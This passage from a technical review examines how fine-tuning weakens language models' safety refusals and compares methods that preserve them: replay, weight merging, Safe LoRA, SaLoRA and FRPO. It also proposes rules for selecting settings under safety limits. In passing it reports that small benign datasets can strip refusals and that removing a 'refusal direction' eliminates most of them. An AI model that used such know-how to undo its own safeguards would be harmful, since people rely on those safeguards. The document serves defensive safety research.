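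The learning rate schedule is another possible cause. Vishnubhotla and colleagues lowered the rate steadily toward zero over five epochs, so it was still at about 84% of its peak after the first epoch and about 21% after the fourth. Large early steps may make a model less likely to refuse, and smaller later steps may let it regain some of its refusals. If so, the first checkpoint of a five-epoch run is a poor guide to the result of a one-epoch run, because the rate in the shorter run would have fallen to zero by that point.

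Weight decay pulls a LoRA model back toward the aligned one, but it was too weak to matter at the settings Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. Each update shrank the adapter's weights by at most two parts in a million, and the total shrinkage over the roughly 2,300 updates of a maths run was about 0.2%.

Refusals may also really return. Early in training, the model may lower its loss on a new dataset fastest by learning a general habit of answering at once. As it later learns more specific features of the task, it may apply this habit less to requests that look nothing like the training data. The frozen probes suggest that the model would still be able to recognise harm. Nobody has tested this explanation.

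A developer can separate these explanations by sorting the answers to harmful requests at each epoch into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text, as Cao and colleagues did for their models. The developer should also test the same checkpoints on ordinary instructions and on harmless questions that look harmful. If explicit refusals increase while the model still answers harmless requests well, its safety training has probably recovered. If compliance falls on both harmful and ordinary requests, the model has become less capable. If it refuses more requests of every kind, it has become more cautious without regaining its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

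The developer could test the effect of the learning-rate schedule with one more run, training for a single epoch with the rate falling to zero by the end. The resulting model would be compared with the first checkpoint of the five-epoch run, since both would have seen the same examples the same number of times.

### Dataset size

More data usually means more updates, so the two are easy to confuse. With a batch size of 8, 200 updates can cover 1,600 examples once or 100 examples 16 times. The model sees more variety in the first case, but may memorise particular answers in the second.

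Guan and colleagues compared fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on small and full datasets. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 (safest) to 5, and MT-Bench measured usefulness.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.18 | 5.40 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.13 | 3.61 |
| all of Alpaca | 1.38 | 3.92 |
| 100 random Dolly examples | 1.21 | 2.91 |
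| all of Dolly | 1.61 | 3.36 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred random examples left the harmfulness score almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on the full Alpaca and Dolly datasets raised it. Repeated measurements varied by about 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the increase for Alpaca is uncertain and Dolly's is somewhat clearer. The small datasets reduced usefulness even more than the full ones did.

But even a small dataset can undo safety training. Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 random Alpaca examples. The two studies used different models, settings and scoring rules, and any of these differences could have affected the results more than the number of examples.

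A large dataset doesn't always do damage either. In the ORCA runs by Kim and colleagues, the model kept its refusals almost as well with 50,000 examples as with 15,000, although the larger sample required about three times as many updates per epoch. Together with the flat results for the 18 runs in which models kept their refusals, this suggests that more training makes little difference when the data don't weaken refusals in the first place.

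None of these comparisons varied the number of distinct examples while holding the number of updates fixed. To isolate the effect of dataset size, a researcher could train models for 1,000 updates each on 500, 2,000 and 8,000 examples from the same source, with the same batch size and learning rate schedule. Until someone does this, developers have no good evidence that using more or fewer examples preserves refusals.

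### Several tasks in a row

Developers often fine-tune the same model again when new data or a new task arrives. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety training as the first step in this sequence and a single round of fine-tuning as the second. Its Llama-2 and Mistral models became less safe after fine-tuning on school maths, on code or on SST2, a set of short film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The maths result differs from most of those in the 138-model study.

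Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions and then on tool use, for two epochs each. In the harsh version, both stages used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 32. The model reached 64% accuracy on tool use, but it lost much of its new chemistry skill and some of its general ability. A developer who checked only the final tool-use score would have missed these losses.

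They then repeated the sequence, changing only the second stage's learning rate to $10^{-5}$ and its batch size to 16. The model learned both tasks and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as it did under a more compute-intensive method that trains on the model's own outputs to prevent forgetting. In a longer sequence of chemistry, tool use and bar-exam questions, the model again learned each task through ordinary fine-tuning without catastrophic forgetting.

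These results don't show that models keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on several tasks in sequence. The general abilities measured in the two-task experiment did not include safety, and Joshi and colleagues don't report separate safety scores for the stages of the longer experiment. The scores for models trained on a single task give reason for concern. If the 7B model's WildJailbreak losses from the three separate tasks added up, its score would fall from 21.5% to about 3%. The losses may overlap, and the sequence may have used different settings, so measuring the actual effect would require a safety test after each stage.

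There are reasons to expect the loss of safety training to accumulate at least somewhat over repeated fine-tuning. Each new stage in the two-task experiment restarted the learning rate schedule, so each stage repeated the large early updates. If the model refuses reliably only while its weights stay within a safety basin, a second round of fine-tuning also starts closer to the basin's edge than the first did. A dataset that was harmless for the aligned model may then break the refusals of a model that has already been fine-tuned once.

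The order of the training stages also matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an earlier two-step experiment in which safety declined more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. This favours putting any additional safety training last. The 2026 study also tests whether the order of the ordinary tasks makes a difference, by training Mistral-7B on three tasks in all six orders.

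Developers who fine-tune a model repeatedly should compare every stage with the original aligned model as well as with the previous stage. Three successive rises of 4 points in harmful compliance could each be mistaken for sampling error, but together they would add up to 12 points.

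## Changes to the training procedure that retain more safety

Well-chosen training settings reduce the loss of refusals but often don't eliminate it, and finding them can take many runs. Developers can also change the training procedure by training on the model's own answers, averaging its weights with earlier ones, mixing safety examples into the data, or preventing weight updates in certain directions. Adding safety examples has the strongest record of preventing harmful answers, but it often makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

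### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is off-policy, meaning the model learns from answers that people or other models wrote. On-policy training, such as reinforcement learning, uses answers sampled from the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, a scoring rule grades the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. According to Joshi and colleagues, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al., 2026) argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training because it trains on the model's own answers.

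A small calculation makes the argument plausible. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and training only has to eliminate the wrong answers. The smallest change that does this keeps the correct answers in their old proportions and drops the rest. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Here it comes to

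$$\text{KL} = -\log p$$

or about 0.9 for a model that is right 40% of the time. Learning to reproduce one particular 100-token answer takes a much bigger change. If the model initially gives each token a probability of 0.6, the divergence is $-100 \log 0.6$, or about 51. Reinforcement learning won't always find the smallest change, but it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives now and then. Supervised training also pushes the model to copy someone else's wording, format and length.

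The calculation covers answers to the new task, not refusals of other requests, but there is some evidence that the two change together. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) gave safety training to five models and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, under a wide range of settings. The further a model's output probabilities had moved from their starting point, the lower its safety score, although larger models lost less. As with the distance between weights, this is only a correlation.

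Shenfeld and colleagues also introduced self-distillation fine-tuning, which makes on-policy training possible when a developer has only a set of written answers:

1. The model in training, called the student, writes its own answer to a question from the data.
2. A second copy, the teacher, gets the question together with the written answer. At each point in the student's text, it calculates how likely each possible next token is.
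3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. After each update, the teacher's weights move a small part of the way toward the student's, 1% or 5% in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues.

With $x$ for the question, $y^*$ for the written answer and $\hat y$ for the student's own, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\big)$$

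Joshi and colleagues compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B. For each method and task, they chose the settings with the highest sum of task gain and average change in nine earlier abilities. All figures in the table are changes in percentage points:

| New task | Method | Task gain | Nine abilities | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chemistry | supervised | +34.6 | −1.4 | −3.6 | −2.1 |
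| | self-distillation | +37.0 | −3.2 | −8.1 | −4.3 |
| tool use | supervised | +28.5 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| | self-distillation | +28.5 | −2.1 | −5.8 | −2.9 |
| bar exam | supervised | +23.3 | −9.9 | −10.9 | −12.0 |
| | self-distillation | +26.7 | −5.4 | −9.8 | −6.3 |

Self-distillation clearly outperformed supervised training on only one of the three tasks, the bar exam, where it learned more and forgot less. With average forgetting limited to three points, it gained 18.5 points on the exam, compared with 7.3 for supervised training. On chemistry, self-distillation learned a little more but also forgot a little more, and on tool use the methods were almost equal.

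Self-distillation has less of an advantage on the safety scores. It preserved more safety than supervised training did after training on the bar exam, but after training on chemistry it lowered the WildJailbreak score more than twice as much, at the same learning rate and batch size. So training on the model's own outputs doesn't protect refusals by itself. One likely reason is that a model's answers to chemistry questions contain no refusals, so neither method trains it to refuse.

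Self-distillation tolerates a wider range of learning rates before forgetting becomes catastrophic. But training takes about 1.9 times as much compute, or 1.3 times counting evaluation, and the developer must also tune the teacher's speed.

Joshi and colleagues also ran GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. The table compares it with the gentler supervised settings from their Llama experiments:

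| Model and new task | Supervised: task gain | Supervised: earlier abilities | GRPO: task gain | GRPO: earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | +12.1 | +0.6 | +12.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | +18.2 | −1.6 | +21.4 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | +6.2 | −2.7 | +8.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | +24.6 | −3.9 | +21.6 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning retained more than supervised fine-tuning in the small model and about the same in the larger one. The two safety tests are reported only as part of an average of five abilities, so refusals could have fallen by five points while the average changed by only −0.3, if the other scores rose. A reward for correct answers doesn't penalise lost refusals any more than the supervised loss does. Sabbaghi and colleagues include reinforcement learning among the kinds of later fine-tuning that can reduce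 safety.

Direct preference optimization, which Taraghi and colleagues used for some of their adapters, measures the better answer $y^+$ and the worse answer $y^-$ in each pair against the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient shrinks once the better answer is well ahead of the worse one, whereas supervised training keeps changing the model until it reproduces the text. The shrinking gradient could limit forgetting. But the pairs often come from other models, which makes the training off-policy. Joshi and colleagues suggest that preference optimization needs the same kind of comparison at well-chosen settings.

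### Averaging the weights

If refusals fail when the weights move too far, a developer can pull them back. Kim and colleagues propose an exponential moving average, a second set of weights that follows the trained ones:

$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t} = \eta\, \theta_{\text{EMA},t-1} + (1-\eta)\, \theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after update $t$, and $\eta$ is the share of the old average that survives each update. They tested several values on Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Dolly, and also tried averaging less often:

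| Averaging | $\eta$ | AdvBench attack success | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 15.96% | 4.46 |
| every update | 0.01 | 10.19% | 4.00 |
| every update | 0.25 | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| every update | 0.4 | 0% | 3.29 |
| every 5 updates | 0.25 | 12.12% | 3.56 |
| every 10 updates | 0.25 | 12.69% | 3.51 |

At $\eta = 0.25$, attack success was lower than in the best run with tuned settings (4.62%). The averaged model scored 80.0% on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, about the same as default fine-tuning and five points above the tuned run. On Alpaca, averaging reduced attack success from 18.46% to 3.08%.

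But the printed formula can't produce these results by retaining the original weights. After $t$ updates, those weights make up only $\eta^t$ of the average, which at $\eta = 0.25$ falls to 0.1% after five updates. By the end of a run, the average consists almost entirely of the last few versions of the model. The paper is also unclear about whether training continues from the averaged weights. If it does, the formula just shortens every update by a quarter, like a slightly lower learning rate, and averaging every five updates would work about as well as averaging every time.

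The results look more like those of a procedure that mixes the original weights $\theta_0$ back into the model as it trains. Suppose each update moves the weights by $s$ in the same direction, and after every $k$ updates the procedure replaces a share $\eta$ of the model with $\theta_0$. The distance from $\theta_0$ after each mixing then settles at

$$d = \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\, k s$$

With $\eta = 0.25$, the model can move at most three updates' worth away from the aligned model if mixing happens after every update, and 15 if it happens after every fifth. At $\eta = 0.01$ the limit is 99. This limit only partly matches the results in the table. Attack success rises with it in every run except the one at $\eta = 0.01$, which has the loosest limit but a lower attack success rate than the runs that mix every five or ten updates. The limit also can't explain the low usefulness score at $\eta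 = 0.4$, because a model held closer to the aligned one should behave more like it. The paper's text gives the weight as 0.1, but the ablation lists the 2.70% result under 0.25, so it is worth checking the code before copying the method.

As with the tuned settings, the usefulness tests can't show that the averaged model learned anything from Dolly.

Merging after training is simpler. The developer takes a weighted average of the finished model and the original:

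$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + w\,\theta_0$$

Kim and colleagues found that $w = 0.5$ brought attack success below 3%, while usefulness stayed fairly steady. For a LoRA model, this merge multiplies the adapter's contribution $BA$ by $1-w$, so a developer can try several values without retraining and keep the smallest $w$ that restores refusals. The merge weakens everything the adapter learned, including the new task, so the developer has to measure task accuracy at each value.

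### Replaying safety examples

Replay mixes examples of earlier behaviour into the new data. An early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023), found that a training set with about 3% safety examples made models substantially safer, though it was mostly adding safety to models that had little of it. *Unforgotten Safety* cites this study for the finding that up to 5% is enough and that larger shares can cause over-refusal.

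*Unforgotten Safety* compares several ways to use such examples. The researchers trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half with harmful requests and half with harmless ones that look similar. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths, film reviews or code. The methods that needed safety examples could reuse a small number, equal to 5% of the task data:

- DER stores the aligned model's raw next-token scores (logits) on the safety examples, and penalises the fine-tuned model for departing from them.
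- A-GEM doesn't train on the safety examples directly. It checks whether an update would raise the loss on them, and removes the part that would.
- LwF uses no safety examples. It keeps the model's final hidden states on the new task's data close to those of the aligned model.
- EWC penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for safety, using the Fisher information.
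- MagMax merges models. For each weight, it compares the change from the base model after safety training with the change after fine-tuning, and keeps the larger.

In A-GEM, if the task gradient $g$ and the safety gradient $g_s$ conflict, meaning that $g^\top g_s < 0$, the method replaces $g$ with

$$g - \frac{g^\top g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s$$

The table shows attack success, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, followed by the task score:

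| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6 | 1.6% / 95.4 | 0.4% / 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8 | 2.2% / 90.4 | 9.3% / 14.6 |

DER and A-GEM prevented nearly all the loss of safety and lowered task scores by at most three points. On the 500-question maths test, a difference that small is close to the sampling error. EWC did badly on maths and code, so protecting individual weights according to their importance isn't enough, at least at the strength tested.

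These results probably overstate how well replay works. The stored examples came from the same collection as the original safety training, and a developer who fine-tunes a commercial chat model rarely has access to its safety data. The model had also learned all its refusals from that one collection. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the real Llama-2 chat model on Dolly, mixing in a public safety dataset lowered attack success only from 15.96% to 4.81%. Their A-GEM run reached 0.58%, but its score on harmless prompts dropped from 80.5% to 67.6%.

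Over-refusal also rose in *Unforgotten Safety*, where models trained with DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1% to 3% with LwF. These figures seem to come from separate runs in which a tenth of the data was harmful, so the rates may differ when all the data is benign.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* separates two things that replay can do. It can train the model to produce a supplied answer to each safety example, or train it to match the aligned model's logits. The loss has a switch for each:

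$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{logits}}$$

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row: Python code, summaries of German news and science questions. To the 5,000 examples of each task they added the same 500 replay examples, 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. They ran every combination of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to 0 or 1. The table gives averages over three task orders, with attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and over-refusal on two sets of harmless ones:

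| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | aligned model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| | no replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| | supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| | matching logits | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | aligned model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| | no replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
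| | supplied answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| | matching logits | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| | both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Matching logits comes closest to preserving the aligned model's safety behavior as it was. On both models, it kept attack success slightly below the aligned model's level and changed over-refusal by at most about five points. Training on supplied answers made the models much more cautious than they were before fine-tuning, and Llama's over-refusal on XSTest rose fivefold. Which method is better depends on how safe the model was originally. Matching logits restored nearly all of Llama's lost refusals with almost no downside. Mistral answered half of all harmful requests even before fine-tuning, so restoring its original behavior still left it answering about half.

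Ordinary fine-tuning, without replay, also made Llama refuse fewer harmless requests. Its refusal rate on those in OR-Bench-Hard fell from 72% in the aligned model to 11%. Using logits to restore the model's refusals also restores the excessive ones.

The two forms of replay seem to work differently inside the model. The researchers located a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, and removed it while the model answered. This eliminated 71% of refusals in Llama trained to match logits, about as much as in the aligned model, but only 6% in Llama trained on supplied answers. Training on supplied answers seems to have taught the model a partly new way to refuse, although another layer or direction could account for the remaining refusals.

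Replay hardly affected task performance. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with or without it. Without replay, safety depended much more on task order. Llama's final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across the six orders and was highest when science questions came last. With both forms of replay, it never exceeded 2.1%.

Adjusting the mix of replay examples gives some control over how often the model refuses harmless requests. In two of the Mistral runs with both forms of replay, over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 and 15 points when the share of harmless examples rose from 30% to 50%, but attack success rose by 6 points and 1 point.

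Matching logits requires storage as well as data. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so at 16-bit precision the logits for a 200-token answer take up about 50 megabytes, and those for 500 such answers take up about 26 gigabytes. The alternative to storing the logits is to keep the aligned model in memory during training.

### Keeping updates away from safety

Some methods restrict the weight changes themselves. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects a LoRA update after training:

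1. For each adapted matrix, subtract the weights of the base model, the version before any chat training, from those of the aligned model. The difference is $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$.
2. Calculate $P = VV^\top / \lVert V \rVert_F$, where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$.
3. Multiply the LoRA update $\Delta W$ by $P$, and measure how closely the result points in the same direction as $\Delta W$, using the cosine of the angle between them.
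4. If the cosine is at or below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $P\Delta W$. Otherwise keep $\Delta W$.

The idea is that $V$ marks the directions in which alignment changed the model, so an update that stays within them should do less damage. But $V$ contains everything that post-training changed, including the ability to follow instructions. $P$ also scales each direction by an amount that depends on $V$, whereas a true projection would leave the permitted part of an update at its original size. $P$ may therefore shrink the whole update, and a smaller update could by itself preserve refusals.

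*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* independently tests Safe LoRA on the models trained without replay. At $\tau = 0.5$, it cut Llama's attack success from 38.3% to 20.3%, still far above the original 5.8%, and raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. It didn't help Mistral, whose attack success was 72.4% with Safe LoRA and 69.6% without it. In a separate run on one task order, raising $\tau$ to 1, which replaces every update, lowered Mistral's attack success from 77.5% to 50.4%. That is about where the aligned model began, but the correction may also have undone what the model learned from fine-tuning, and the researchers didn't measure task accuracy to check. They also didn't tune $\tau$ for each model, so tuning it might improve the results.

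Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, build the restriction into the training, and don't need the base model:

1. Collect about 300 harmful requests with safe answers and run them through the aligned model.
2. At each adapted matrix $W$, record the outputs and find the 32 directions that account for most of their strength. Call the matrix of these directions $U$.
3. Build the fixed matrix $C = I - UU^\top$, which deletes those 32 directions from anything it multiplies and leaves the rest unchanged.
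4. Give the adapter starting values $B_0$ and $A_0$ based on $W$ and the new task's data, and subtract their effect so that training still starts at the aligned model.
5. Train $A$ and $B$ as usual, but pass the adapter's output through $C$.

For an input $x$, the layer's output is then

$$h = Wx + C\,(BA - B_0A_0)\,x$$

Because $U^\top C = 0$, we have $U^\top h = U^\top W x$. For any given input, the layer's output along the 32 protected directions is therefore the same as in the aligned model, however long training lasts. This guarantee applies to each layer separately. The adapter can still change the output in all other directions, which changes the inputs to later layers and can change their protected outputs.

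Li and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca for one epoch at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that drew an unsafe answer, as labelled by Llama Guard 3, with adapters of rank 16:

| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
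| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

On the Llama models, SaLoRA prevented over 80% of the increase. However, the test requests and the requests used to find the protected directions both came from AdvBench, so the test doesn't show how well the protection carries over to other kinds of requests. Mistral ended up safer than it started, which a method that only preserves behaviour shouldn't achieve. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened other features and left the safety features relatively stronger. Mistral may instead have become more likely to refuse requests in general, including harmless ones, but they report no over-refusal rates.

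SaLoRA did not reduce task accuracy. On eight tests of common sense, the 7B Llama model averaged 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA at rank 16. The special starting values account for much of this accuracy, because without them SaLoRA scored below LoRA. SaLoRA needed about seven extra minutes of preparation for a three-hour run. The developer can multiply $B$ by $C$ afterwards, so the finished model needs no extra module, although the saved adapter takes up twice the space.

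*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later retested SaLoRA against ordinary LoRA, training two smaller models on 5,000 Alpaca examples and testing them with 100 harmful requests. Qwen3-4B refused all 100 before training and 99 after training with either method. Llama-3.2-3B refused 82 before training, 95 after LoRA and 99 after SaLoRA. It remains unclear whether SaLoRA preserves safety better than LoRA, because LoRA reduced refusals by at most one, leaving almost no loss for SaLoRA to prevent, and the four-refusal difference between the methods on Llama could easily be chance.

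### Making the original safety training sturdier

All these methods work only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses them. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead change the safety training that comes before. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the model as it stands. Their method, FRPO, maximises the lowest average reward among all models within a set KL divergence of it, on the assumption that later fine-tuning will end up somewhere in that neighbourhood. The problem reduces to maximising

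$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

for each request, where $r$ is the reward of a sampled answer and a smaller $\lambda$ guards against larger changes. A separate penalty keeps the model close to the one from which the safety training started.

The formula gives bad answers extra weight. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, for a reward of 1, and complies 1% of the time, for a reward of 0. Its average reward is 0.99, which leaves ordinary training little to improve. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives only 0.46, so training keeps working on the remaining 1%. This is a sensible defence because fine-tuning can most easily strengthen answers that the model already gives occasionally.

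Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safety during later supervised and reinforcement learning, preserved performance on the new tasks and needed no extra computation. The protection applies only while fine-tuning stays within the assumed distance. Most settings in their GSM8K runs stayed within it, and the models' helpfulness had nearly collapsed by the time they reached the limit. Only a developer who controls the original safety training can use the method, so someone who downloads a finished chat model still has to rely on replay, merging or careful settings.

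## Choosing settings for both task performance and safety

After trying several settings, a developer has to pick one of the fine-tuned models. A developer who looks only at the score on the new task can give up many of the model's earlier abilities for a tiny improvement in that score.

### What choosing by task score costs

Joshi and colleagues compared two ways of choosing settings for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions. From 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, they picked one by chemistry score alone and another by chemistry score and earlier abilities together. The first gained 36.8 points on chemistry and lost 8.5 points on the average of nine earlier abilities. The second gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4. Choosing by chemistry score alone therefore added 2.2 points on chemistry, about nine of the 407 test questions, but increased the loss in earlier abilities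 by 7.1 points.

This mistake is easy to make because the best settings have very similar task scores. The researchers compared settings on 100 validation questions, separate from the 407 test questions. At 70% accuracy, one model's score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Averaging over three seeds helps a little, but a two-point lead could still be luck. Which of the good settings scores highest is therefore largely a matter of chance, and it may be one that causes a lot of forgetting.

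Choosing settings by task score alone sometimes causes no extra forgetting. On tool use, and with supervised fine-tuning on the bar exam, it led to the same setting as choosing by task score and forgetting together. With self-distillation on the bar exam, it led to a setting with 0.1 points more task gain and 3.1 points more forgetting. Developers can't tell which case they are in unless they measure the model's earlier abilities.

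### Two selection rules

Joshi and colleagues propose two rules that count forgetting. Write $s$ for a combination of settings, $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ for the task gain and $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ for the change in the average of the earlier abilities, which is negative when the model forgets. The first rule maximises the sum:

$$\max_s \; \Delta_{\text{task}}(s) + \Delta_{\text{prior}}(s)$$

The second maximises the task gain within a fixed loss budget $\epsilon$:

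$$\max_s \; \Delta_{\text{task}}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\Delta_{\text{prior}}(s) \le \epsilon$$

The table shows the task gain from supervised fine-tuning of the 7B model under each rule:

| New task | Budget of 2 points | Budget of 3 points | Highest sum | Forgetting at the highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chemistry | +34.6 | +35.6 | +34.6 | 1.4 |
| tool use | +25.1 | +28.5 | +28.5 | 2.8 |
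| bar exam | +7.3 | +7.3 | +23.3 | 9.9 |

The choice of rule makes little difference for chemistry and tool use. It matters a lot for the bar exam, where the sum rule selects a setting that scores 16 more points on the exam but has almost ten points of forgetting. The sum rule gives equal weight to a point on the exam and a point of average earlier ability, and whether that is appropriate depends on what the model is for.

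### Why safety needs its own limit

Both rules combine refusal scores with scores for unrelated abilities. Each of the nine categories has the same weight, so an 18-point fall in one of them lowers the average by only 2 points. Under the sum rule, a gain of just over 2 points on the new task would outweigh that fall. Something similar happened with the 14B model on the bar exam, where the setting with the highest sum cut the WildJailbreak score from 32.8% to 15.2%.

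An average score can completely hide a loss of safety when another score rises. When the 14B model was fine-tuned on chemistry, its WildJailbreak score fell by 7.9 points and its coding score rose by 8.2. Together, the two changes raised the average slightly.

A developer can avoid this by giving safety a limit of its own:

$$\max_s \; \Delta_{\text{task}}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\Delta_{\text{prior}}(s) \le \epsilon, \quad H_b(s) \le h_b \text{ for every } b, \quad O(s) \le o$$

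Here $H_b$ is harmful compliance on benchmark $b$, $O$ is over-refusal, and $h_b$ and $o$ are the highest values the developer will accept. The limit on over-refusal rules out models that meet the harmful compliance limits by refusing everything. Giving safety a larger weight in the sum would not enforce these limits, because a large enough task gain could still outweigh any loss of refusals.

Suppose the developer allows a loss of up to 2 points on the average and 5 points on each safety test. The 14B model's settings for chemistry and tool use lower the average by 1.3 and 1.6 points, which is within the limit. But both fail because they lower the WildJailbreak score by 7.9 and 6.2 points.

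The limit can be relative to the aligned model or absolute. A relative limit keeps fine-tuning from making the model less safe, but it is a weak standard for a model like Mistral-7B, which answered about half of harmful requests before fine-tuning. For such a model, a developer may want an absolute limit that the aligned model doesn't meet.

### Searching with fewer runs

Testing all 21 settings with three seeds takes 63 training runs. Joshi and colleagues suggest a shorter search, based on their finding that low learning rates and small batches often learn well and forget little:

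1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate. In their sweep, these were 16 and $3 \times 10^{-5}$.
2. If the model has lost more than 2 points of its earlier abilities, try the middle one of the lower rates. Otherwise, try the middle one of the higher rates. Continue until no rates are left.
3. Take the setting with the highest sum so far, and try the next larger batch size at the same learning rate.
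4. If the sum improves, repeat the search at the larger batch size. If not, stop.

With seven learning rates, step 2 ends after testing three settings. The larger batch size never helped the 7B model, so the search needed four settings per task instead of 21. The researchers checked the search's choices against the results of their full sweep. Both picked the same setting on chemistry and on tool use, but on the bar exam the search's choice scored 2.72 points lower on the sum.

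The bar exam result follows from how the search works. The best setting in the full sweep had a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and caused 9.9 points of forgetting. The search tries that rate only if the model has lost no more than 2 points at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and evidently it had lost more. The search's setting may well have been better for safety, because the model lost 11 to 12 points on each safety test with the full sweep's setting, and lower rates usually preserve more safety.

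Developers can also run fewer tests on each model. Most of the nine abilities rose and fell together across settings, so a few of them can stand in for the rest. Of the 84 possible sets of three tests, 23 led to the same chemistry settings as all nine tests, for both supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation. The researchers picked one of these 23 sets, which tests general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH) and refusal of harmful prompts (WildGuardTest), and it also reproduced every choice on the other two tasks. The choice among the 23 sets mattered little, since 12 of them reproduced every choice and the worst of the 23 lowered the sum by less than 1.4 points.

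But the three tests lead to the same choice as the nine-ability average would, so they have the same weakness on safety. They also leave out WildJailbreak, the safety test whose score usually fell most. A developer can use two or three tests for general ability but should still run the full set of safety tests.

### Accuracy and harmfulness side by side

Vishnubhotla and colleagues illustrate how the limit determines the choice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on school maths with ordinary LoRA and with Safe LoRA, which corrects the update after training. For ordinary LoRA, they picked the most accurate model across ranks, layers and epochs. For Safe LoRA, they picked both the safest and the most accurate.

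| Model | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| aligned model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |

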